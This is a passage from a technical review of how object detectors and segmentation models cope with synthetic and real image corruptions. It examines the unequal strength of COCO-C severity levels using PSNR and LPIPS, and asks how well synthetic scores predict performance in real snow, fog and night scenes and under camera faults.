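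A different method might recover more from defocused images, so we can't conclude that they contain nothing more to find. A corruption can also cause a large loss without creating misleading edges. The small YOLO-World lost most of its clean AP even under Pathak and colleagues' smooth version of pixelation.

### What the transformer results add

If SegFormer is more robust because it relies less on texture, its advantage should be largest where texture is damaged. This is true when the advantage is measured in points of mIoU. SegFormer-B5 beats Xception-71 by an average of 33 points on the seven corruptions that Kamann and Rother describe as texture-destroying (snow, frost, JPEG and four kinds of noise), and by 11 points on brightness, contrast and the four blurs.

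But Xception-71 also loses much more on the texture-destroying corruptions than on the others, which left SegFormer-B5 more room to improve there. On those corruptions, Xception-71 drops an average of 55.0 points from its clean score and SegFormer-B5 drops 25.9, or 53% less. On the others, they drop 17.9 and 10.7 points, a 40% reduction. SegFormer's advantage is therefore only somewhat greater where texture is damaged, and much of it extends to the other corruptions.

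*SegFormer* reports a relative improvement of up to 588% under Gaussian noise. That figure matches a comparison with ICNet, which scores only 8.4. The improvement over Xception-71 is still 288%.

The order of the corruptions changes less than the scores. SegFormer-B5's six lowest results are for snow, frost, shot noise, Gaussian noise, JPEG and impulse noise, all from Kamann and Rother's texture-destroying group. The main change is that the network, which has largely overcome noise, now does clearly worse on snow (40.7) than on any type of noise.

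Using a transformer does not guarantee this improvement. Gao and colleagues list COCO-C results for Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 and with Swin-T, a small transformer backbone. The averages over all 15 corruptions are almost the same, 15.9 and 16.0. The Swin-T version is only 1.3 points better under noise and is 10 points worse under reduced contrast (12.9 against 22.9). SegFormer's success with noise must therefore also depend on something other than attention, such as its size, design or training.

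Training on stylised images also tests the role of texture, because it makes texture an unreliable clue. The stylised images that Michaelis and colleagues added to training helped against every corruption, whereas they should have helped mainly against corruptions that damage texture if texture were the whole explanation. This supports the idea that relying strongly on texture is harmful, but it also suggests that the benefit of stylised training extends beyond texture.

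### Pixel change is a poor guide to the loss

It would be convenient if the harm a corruption does depended simply on how much it changes the image. Michaelis and colleagues tested this on Pascal-C with the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which measures the typical difference between the clean and corrupted values of a pixel:

$$RMSE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the clean and corrupted values, and $N$ is the number of values in the image. The correlation between RMSE and rPC was 0.45, so Faster R-CNN tended to keep more of its score under corruptions that changed the pixels more.

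They also used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images in small windows and equals 1 when the images are identical. Its correlation with rPC was 0.48, this time in the expected direction: the detector did better on images that stayed more similar to the originals. Squaring the correlations shows that RMSE and SSIM each account for less than a quarter of the variation in rPC. With only 15 corruptions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and neither does. Neither measure appears to predict the loss well, and claiming that larger changes are better for a detector would require more evidence.

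Michaelis and colleagues explain the result by comparing fog and brightness, which change the whole image but leave local structure intact, with impulse noise, which they say alters only a few pixels. Their account of fog and brightness is convincing, but impulse noise is a weak example because it alters about 61% of pixels at level 5. Its average RMSE over the five levels is also not much lower than fog's (roughly 0.19 versus 0.23, calculated from Becker and colleagues' measurements on COCO). Pixelation and JPEG compression are better examples, since they change pixel values very little and can still cause large drops in performance.

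### Severity levels are not equally strong

The main objection to ranking corruptions is that their severity levels have no common scale. Level 3 is the third of five presets for both noise and JPEG compression, but nobody adjusted the presets to be equally strong. A corruption could rank as the most harmful only because its presets are harsher.

Becker and colleagues measured the strength of every level on COCO images. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the RMSE in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 1, it is

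$$PSNR = 20 \log_{10}\frac{1}{RMSE}$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. An RMSE of 0.1 gives 20 dB, and each halving of the RMSE adds about 6 dB. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08, the preset for level 1, should have a PSNR of about 21.9 dB. The measured value is slightly higher, at 22.3 dB, because the corruption function clips pixel values to the range 0 to 1, which makes some errors smaller.

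The table gives the PSNR at all five levels. The last column gives YOLO-World's AP50 on COCO-C from Belal and colleagues, with scores that match their level 4 results. The detector's AP50 on clean COCO images is 51.9.

| Corruption | Level 1 (dB) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | YOLO-World AP50, level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 7.8 |
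| Shot noise | 22.1 | 18.5 | 15.6 | 12.3 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Impulse noise | 20.0 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 6.7 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6 | 23.6 | 22.2 | 21.4 | 20.7 | 22.6 |
| Glass blur | 23.5 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 | 6.1 |
| Motion blur | 23.8 | 21.8 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 18.5 | 13.4 |
| Zoom blur | 19.1 | 18.1 | 17.8 | 17.2 | 16.9 | 10.1 |
| Snow | 15.3 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 8.5 | 23.5 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 32.0 |
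| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 | 45.9 |
| Brightness | 21.7 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 47.3 |
| Contrast | 16.9 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 27.5 |
| Elastic transform | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 | 30.2 |
| Pixelate | 27.7 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 6.2 |
| JPEG | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 | 14.0 |

Gaussian noise goes from 22.3 dB at level 1 to 10.6 dB at level 5, so its RMSE almost quadruples. JPEG compression goes only from 28.1 to 24.4 dB, and even its strongest level changes the pixels less than the weakest Gaussian noise. Fog starts at 13.9 dB and then hardly changes. The steepness of a curve of score against severity may therefore reflect how far apart the presets are.

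Some corruptions do not get steadily stronger as the severity level rises. Glass blur has a slightly higher PSNR at level 2 than at level 1, and again at level 4 than at level 3. Frost is strongest at level 3. The elastic transform, which has unusual presets, is strongest at the two lowest levels.

Whether a corruption worsens steadily from level to level depends partly on the measure. Becker and colleagues also used LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network computes from two images and is higher when the images differ more. By this measure, glass blur and frost worsen steadily, with glass blur rising from 0.249 to 0.491. Zoom blur, which looks regular in PSNR, goes up and down slightly. The irregular order of glass blur's levels in PSNR may therefore matter little to a network. The elastic transform is irregular by both measures.

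The SSIM values in the same study need more caution. Becker and colleagues report one minus SSIM, so a larger number means more damage. They report 0.067 for Gaussian noise at level 5 and 0.163 for fog at level 1. Strong noise would normally damage local patterns far more than light fog, so a setting in the calculation, such as the assumed range of pixel values, may have affected these results.

### What remains of the ranking

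At level 4, fog changes pixels slightly more than noise does, with a PSNR of 12.2 dB compared with 12.3 to 13.1 dB for the three kinds of noise. Yet YOLO-World keeps 88% of its clean AP50 in fog and only 13% to 15% in noise. Harsher noise presets therefore cannot explain the difference, at least when harshness is measured by PSNR.

Snow at level 4 and brightness at level 5 have similar PSNR, at 9.6 and 9.4 dB. YOLO-World's AP50 is 23.5 in snow at level 4, compared with 47.3 under brightness at level 4, which is a little weaker than level 5. Snow also lightens the image, so much of its additional harm probably comes from the flakes and the reduced contrast. Defocus and glass blur have almost the same PSNR at level 4 (21.4 and 21.3 dB), but AP50 is 22.6 under defocus blur and 6.1 under glass blur.

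Across all 15 corruptions, the correlation between PSNR and AP50 at level 4 is −0.44. Corruptions that change the pixels less again tend to produce lower scores, much as Michaelis and colleagues found with a different detector on Pascal-C. The PSNR and AP50 measurements come from separate groups, whose corruption code may differ slightly, but it would take a large difference to produce the expected strong positive correlation.

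The objection about unequal levels is stronger under LPIPS. By that measure, Gaussian noise at level 4 is a much stronger corruption than fog (0.595 against 0.340), so part of the difference in their effects may come from the presets. But LPIPS does not predict the scores well either. Its correlation with AP50 is −0.38 over the 12 corruptions other than shot noise, snow and brightness. A negative correlation is expected, but pixelation has the lowest LPIPS of the 12 and the second-lowest AP50.

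Reduced contrast is the clearest case of a corruption that looks mild because of its presets. At level 5, its LPIPS is 0.598, almost exactly that of Gaussian noise at level 4, and it cuts YOLO-World's AP to 5.4. Gaussian noise at level 4 leaves an AP50 of 7.8, and AP can't be higher than AP50, so the two corruptions are similarly destructive. The texture explanation can account for this. Mild contrast reduction is harmless, but at level 5 the scene has so few brightness steps left that rounding erases many of the small differences that make up a texture.

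The individual results are therefore more reliable than the ranking of corruption families. Noise severely harms most of these models, while fog and extra brightness have mild effects on most of them, even though both change pixels a great deal. Snow and frost are worse than fog in every column of the single-corruption table. Where blur ranks depends on image size, and where contrast ranks depends on the severity level. The "weather" and "digital" families each mix corruptions that have little in common, so an average for either family does little to explain why a model fails.

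Aerial photographs and pictures of camouflaged animals would test these explanations well. A car photographed from the air may be only 20 pixels wide, so blur and pixelation should rank among the worst corruptions, as they do on COCO-C. A camouflaged animal differs only slightly from its background in texture and outline, so fog or reduced contrast could hide the animal completely, even though a car on a road would still be easy to see.

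## Whether the scores predict performance in real conditions

Developers can use COCO-C to estimate how a detector will handle winter without waiting for snow, but only if models that do well on synthetic corruptions also do well in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. When they introduced the benchmark, Michaelis and colleagues claimed that a varied set of corruptions, unseen in training, is a useful approximation for predicting performance in such conditions.

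The 15 corruptions include neither rain nor night. The scores are informative about these conditions only if a model that copes with many unfamiliar corruptions also copes with ones nobody simulated. Even for conditions that are simulated, a score could help identify the better of two models without helping to estimate how much performance either will lose in real conditions.

### Real rain, snow and night

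BDD100K contains 100,000 driving videos recorded in different weather and at different times of day, with labelled boxes for one frame per video. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images and tested it on clear, rainy and snowy ones. In a second experiment, they trained it on daytime images and tested it on night-time ones. They repeated both experiments with stylised training images. The table gives AP, with the share of the clear or daytime score in brackets.

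| Test images | Trained on ordinary images | Trained on stylised images | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 27.8 | 20.9 | 27.7 |
| Rain | 27.6 (99.3%) | 21.0 (100.5%) | 28.0 (101.1%) |
| Snow | 23.6 (84.9%) | 18.7 (89.5%) | 24.2 (87.4%) |
| Day | 30.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| Night | 21.5 (71.7%) | 16.8 (70.0%) | 22.5 (75.0%) |

Rain makes almost no difference, but Michaelis and colleagues warn that many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads, so we can infer little from this result about driving through a downpour. The ordinary detector loses 4.2 points in snow and 8.5 at night.

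These losses are far smaller than those on Cityscapes-C (detection), where the same type of detector kept only 33.4% of its clean score. The two datasets differ in their images and classes, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, using the Cityscapes-C figure to predict performance on a snowy day would have greatly overestimated the loss. The synthetic average includes very strong noise and blur, which are probably rare in footage from a working car camera.

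Adding stylised images to the training set helps in all three real conditions, as it does on the synthetic benchmarks, but the gains are small. It raises AP by 0.4 points in rain, 0.6 in snow and 1.0 at night, compared with 5.0 on Cityscapes-C. Differences of half a point could be due to chance. The detector had also lost less AP on BDD100K, so there was less to recover. The extra training recovers 14% of the loss in snow, 12% at night and 21% on Cityscapes-C.

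Training on stylised images alone is a clearer case of failed prediction. It raised mPC on Cityscapes-C, which suggested that it would help on street scenes. On BDD100K, however, it lowers AP in every condition, including from 21.5 to 16.8 at night, and night AP as a share of daytime AP also falls slightly. It lowered mPC on COCO-C, so COCO-C was the better predictor in this case, although its images are less similar to those in BDD100K than Cityscapes-C's are.

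### Foggy Cityscapes

Michaelis and colleagues' third test used Foggy Cityscapes. They list it under natural distortions, but its fog is synthetic. Its makers added fog to the Cityscapes photographs with an algorithm that takes distance into account. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, give the standard optical model for such fog:

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

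$R(x)$ is the clean image at pixel $x$, $A$ is the light that the fog scatters towards the camera, and $t(x)$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. That share shrinks with the distance $d(x)$, at a rate set by the attenuation coefficient $\beta$. In the densest of the three fogs, $\beta$ is 0.02 per metre, so a car 10 metres away keeps 82% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. The effect of the fog in COCO-C does not vary with distance.

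| Training images | Clean | β = 0.005 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 30.2 (83.0%) | 25.1 (69.0%) | 18.7 (51.4%) |
| Stylised | 28.5 | 26.2 (91.9%) | 24.7 (86.7%) | 22.5 (78.9%) |
| Both | 36.3 | 32.2 (88.7%) | 29.9 (82.4%) | 26.2 (72.2%) |

In the densest fog, adding stylised images to the training data recovers 7.5 of the 17.7 points (42%) that the ordinary detector loses, a much larger share than in real snow or at night. This is good evidence that the training method works on fog not used to develop it, but weaker evidence about real fog. Michaelis and colleagues conclude from the three tests that synthetic and natural robustness are connected. They tested one detector with three kinds of training, so they could not measure how close the connection is across models.

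### Segmentation models on real street images

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) measured how well synthetic scores predict real-world performance in semantic segmentation. They scored models trained on Cityscapes on two test sets. The synthetic set was the Cityscapes validation set with the 15 standard corruptions at severity level 3, because they considered level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. The real set was ACDC, which contains street images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, in places similar to those in Cityscapes.

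The researchers compared 26 combinations of architecture and backbone, from U-Net and PSPNet to SegFormer, Mask2Former and InternImage. They calculated the correlation between the two mIoU scores across these models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 |
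| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The worst-corruption score, GAM, correlates with performance on ACDC slightly more strongly than the mean does. The choice of metric has little effect on the correlations, which are 0.78 to 0.86 with accuracy averaged over classes instead of mIoU, and 0.69 to 0.77 with pixel accuracy.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers don't need to photograph bad conditions. The overall correlation of 0.759 supports a weaker claim, because it means the synthetic mean accounts for about 58% of the variance in real scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model with the better synthetic mean also does better on ACDC in about 77% of randomly chosen pairs. The figure is 83% for snow but 61% for fog, which is not much better than the 50%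 expected by chance.

The weak results for fog and brightness are also uncertain. With 26 independent models, a correlation must exceed about 0.39 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and both are lower. Agnihotri and colleagues tested some combinations at two crop sizes, which adds data points, but the models are not fully independent because six of them are different sizes of SegFormer.

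The result for night is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. ACDC also contains rain images, but the study has no synthetic rain to compare them with.

More surprisingly, artificial frost predicts performance in real fog better than artificial fog does. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost, a half-transparent picture laid over the scene, may affect models in a similar way to fog. Frost may instead predict better because it is a harder test. Most recent models handle artificial fog so well that their scores differ little, while their scores on frost vary more. Difficulty could also explain why scores on artificial snow correlate highly with scores in real snow, in which case the resemblance between the two would matter little. Agnihotri and colleagues remark that their synthetic and real snow images look different to a person. A table comparing scores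 on every corruption with scores in every real condition would help to settle this. If artificial snow predicted night scores as well as it predicts scores in real snow, general difficulty would be the better explanation.

### Ranking models and predicting losses

A correlation between models' synthetic and real scores is evidence that a benchmark ranks the models correctly, but it doesn't show that the benchmark predicts how much their performance will drop. Suppose three models score 30, 40 and 50 on a synthetic test and 50, 55 and 60 in real snow. The correlation is 1, but the synthetic scores are too low by 20, 15 and 10 points. A developer could correct for this by fitting a line to the pairs of scores, but that requires labelled images of real snow, which the benchmark was supposed to make unnecessary.

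Real conditions also vary in severity. The drop in performance in "rain" depends on whether the images show a damp road or a cloudburst, so no single number can predict both.

A further worry is that clean accuracy could produce much of the correlation. If better models score higher on everything, their synthetic and real scores will rise together even if neither test measures robustness. The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores agree among models of equal clean accuracy:

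$$r_{sr \cdot c} = \frac{r_{sr} - r_{sc}\,r_{rc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sc}^2)(1 - r_{rc}^2)}}$$

Here $s$ is the synthetic score, $r$ the real score and $c$ the clean score. If clean accuracy correlated at 0.8 with both of the other scores, the correlation of 0.759 between them would shrink to a partial correlation of 0.33. If it correlated at 0.87 with both, the partial correlation would be close to zero. Agnihotri and colleagues do not report a partial correlation, and neither does *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, which presents the same comparison with ACDC.

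The weak correlations are indirect evidence against the most sceptical reading, that clean accuracy is what links the synthetic and real tests. Extra brightness is one of the mildest corruptions, so a model's score on it should be close to its clean score. SegFormer-B5, for example, loses only 1.4 points. If brightness scores are a rough stand-in for clean accuracy, their correlation of 0.270 with night scores suggests that clean accuracy predicts night performance poorly. It is then unlikely to explain the link, at least for night. Publishing the clean scores alongside the synthetic and real ones would be better evidence than using brightness scores in their place.

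Model type is another possible common cause. Newer transformers tend to do better than older convolutional networks on corrupted images. If they also do better in real weather, the difference between the two groups can produce a high correlation even if the order within each group is random. The benchmark would then correctly rank SegFormer above PSPNet but wouldn't help a developer choose between SegFormer and Mask2Former, which is the choice they are more likely to face.

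All of this evidence concerns segmentation. The detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* uses only synthetic corruptions, which its authors list as a limitation.

### Photographs of real bad weather

For general object detection, the closest thing to a real-weather test is *COCO-O*, by Mao, Chen and colleagues. They searched the internet for unusual pictures of COCO's 80 object classes and labelled 6,782 of them. The images fall into six groups. One group, with 961 images, shows objects in rain, snow and fog. The other five are paintings, cartoons, tattoos, sketches and handmade objects such as origami.

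Mao and colleagues argue that COCO-O tests something COCO-C does not. Faster R-CNN loses 55.7% of its clean score on COCO-O and 49.8% on COCO-C. They also compared both sets with ordinary COCO images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two image collections are in a neural network's features. The distance was 132 for COCO-O and 41 for COCO-C. Sketches and tattoos probably account for much of COCO-O's distance, so the result doesn't show that real weather is further from ordinary photographs than artificial weather is.

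The COCO-O paper reports that scores on COCO-O follow clean COCO scores less closely than scores on COCO-C do, but it gives no direct correlation between COCO-O and COCO-C. A rough correlation can be calculated from the five detector designs that appear both in its results and in those of Michaelis and colleagues.

| Detector and backbone | Clean AP | COCO-C mPC | COCO-O weather AP |
|---|---|---|---|
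| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 36.5 | 17.8 | 25.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 18.2 | 25.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 40.3 | 20.1 | 27.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 39.4 | 20.9 | 30.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101-32x4d | 41.2 | 22.3 | 31.6 |

The clean scores come from Mao and colleagues, whose trained copies are slightly better than the ones from 2019. Across the five detectors, the weather score correlates at 0.97 with mPC on COCO-C and at 0.84 with the clean score, though five detectors are far too few for a firm conclusion. Cascade R-CNN scores higher than Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 on clean images but lower both on COCO-C and in real weather, so for this pair COCO-C predicts the real-weather ranking better than the clean score does.

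The 2019 finding about backbones and heads also holds for real photographs. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-101 adds 2.0 points on clean images and 5.2 in the weather group, while the Cascade head adds 2.9 and 2.7 points, respectively.

The Swin-T backbone is a counterexample. In Gao and colleagues' COCO-C results, Faster R-CNN did no better with Swin-T than with ResNet-50, but on COCO-O's weather images Swin-T leads by 9.1 points. The two research teams may have trained their detectors differently, and the severity level behind the COCO-C figures is unclear. If the difference is real, COCO-C scores don't reflect a large advantage of this backbone in actual bad weather.

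Mao and colleagues deal with the influence of clean accuracy more directly than the ACDC study does. They fitted a line to 11 classic detectors and found that each point of clean AP goes with about 0.45 points on COCO-O. They then define effective robustness as

$$ER = AP_{COCO\text{-}O} - 0.45 \times AP_{COCO}$$

Effective robustness is positive when a detector does better on COCO-O's unusual images than its clean score would suggest. Adding stylised training images raises the effective robustness of Faster R-CNN from −0.41 to 4.12, and its COCO-O score from 16.4 to 20.4. Stylised training also improves results on COCO-C. But much of COCO-O consists of paintings and cartoons, which stylised images resemble, and Mao and colleagues give no separate weather score for this detector.

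The same caution applies to their finding that DETR-type detectors are less robust than traditional ones. DETR has an effective robustness of −1.82 over the six groups, but in the weather group it keeps 71% of its clean score, compared with 67% for Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. Its weakness is in sketches and other artwork, so the overall score is a poor reason to rule it out for driving.

Faster R-CNN's 33% loss in this group is also much larger than its losses in rain and snow on BDD100K. Web searches for bad weather probably return more dramatic pictures, and the objects and scenes differ from those in ordinary COCO photographs, so even real images may not give a realistic estimate of the average loss.

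### Corruptions that follow the depth of the scene

Another approach is to make the synthetic corruptions more realistic. Kar and colleagues built 3D Common Corruptions, a set of 20 corruptions, most of which use each point's distance from the camera. Their fog follows the optical model above. For motion blur, they turn the image into a cloud of points in space, move a virtual camera through it and combine the views, filling the gaps behind objects. Nearby things smear more than distant ones, as they do in real photographs from a moving car. For focus blur, they split the scene into layers by depth and blur each layer according to its distance from the part in focus.

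COCO photographs contain no depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues estimate depth with a neural network called MiDaS. Where the estimate is wrong, the fog or blur will be wrong too. Some of their corruptions, including new light sources and shadows, need a full 3D model of the scene and cannot be made from a single photograph. Low-light noise, which can be, darkens the image and adds sensor noise. It is closer to night than anything in the standard 15 corruptions, although a real street at night also has headlights and reflections.

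Kar and colleagues report that their corruptions expose weaknesses that agree well with those found using more resource-intensive photorealistic rendering. This supports using the less demanding method, but both methods are synthetic. In addition, their main experiments test the estimation of depth and surface direction, not object detection.

The strong agreement between 2D and 3D averages in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* has a similar limit. Three of the eight "3D" corruptions in that comparison (low light, sensor noise and a reduced number of colours) do not use depth, so part of the agreement is between two sets of 2D corruptions. Both averages may also depend on clean accuracy.

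Nearly all detectors fail under the two motion blurs and the depth-based fog. This could mean that similar real conditions are dangerous, or only that these corruptions are too strong. When a 3D corruption has a 2D counterpart, Kar and colleagues set its strength so that both have the same average SSIM at each level. SSIM predicted detection losses only weakly on Pascal-C, so matching it does not guarantee equal difficulty. Testing detectors on real foggy images with a measured visibility distance would show whether they fail as badly in real fog of the same density.

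### Faults inside the camera

Like bad weather, camera and circuit faults can spoil an image. Becker and colleagues tested detectors on COCO with 16 simulated faults, including a damaged focus motor, failed white balance, memory errors and a bad cable between the sensor and the computer, and with the ImageNet-C corruptions. They found abrupt failures that the standard corruptions do not represent well. Their charts cover only four detectors, too few to tell whether detectors that score well on COCO-C also tend to resist such faults.

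The severity levels need even more care here than in COCO-C. Damaged gamma correction, which sets how brightness values map to the screen, has a PSNR of 14.5 dB at level 1 and 29.8 dB at level 2, so the corruption is much stronger at level 1, which is meant to be milder. The broken-sensor fault stays at about 19 dB at all five levels. Neither fault can be expected to cause a steady decline from level 1 to level 5.

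An earlier study, *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), simulated camera faults in autonomous driving and found no detector significantly more robust than the others. The effects of individual faults differed greatly. The two forms of banding tested barely reduced AP, and several detectors kept an AP of at least 70% on images without sharpness correction. But some detectors could not process images at all when the researchers undid demosaicing, the step that reconstructs full colour from the sensor's readings. For faults like these, identifying the fault may matter more than choosing the detector with the best average score.

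COCO-C adds noise to a finished image, whereas real sensor noise arises before the camera's software removes grain, adjusts colours and compresses the file. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) therefore introduces a benchmark that corrupts the raw sensor data, with changes in light, weather, blur and sensor faults. It has one test set for detection and one for segmentation, and leaves out errors in later processing, such as wrong white balance. Because this processing can smooth noise or spread it across neighbouring pixels, a detector may lose more or less accuracy to sensor noise than its COCO-C score suggests, even when the noise starts out equally strong.
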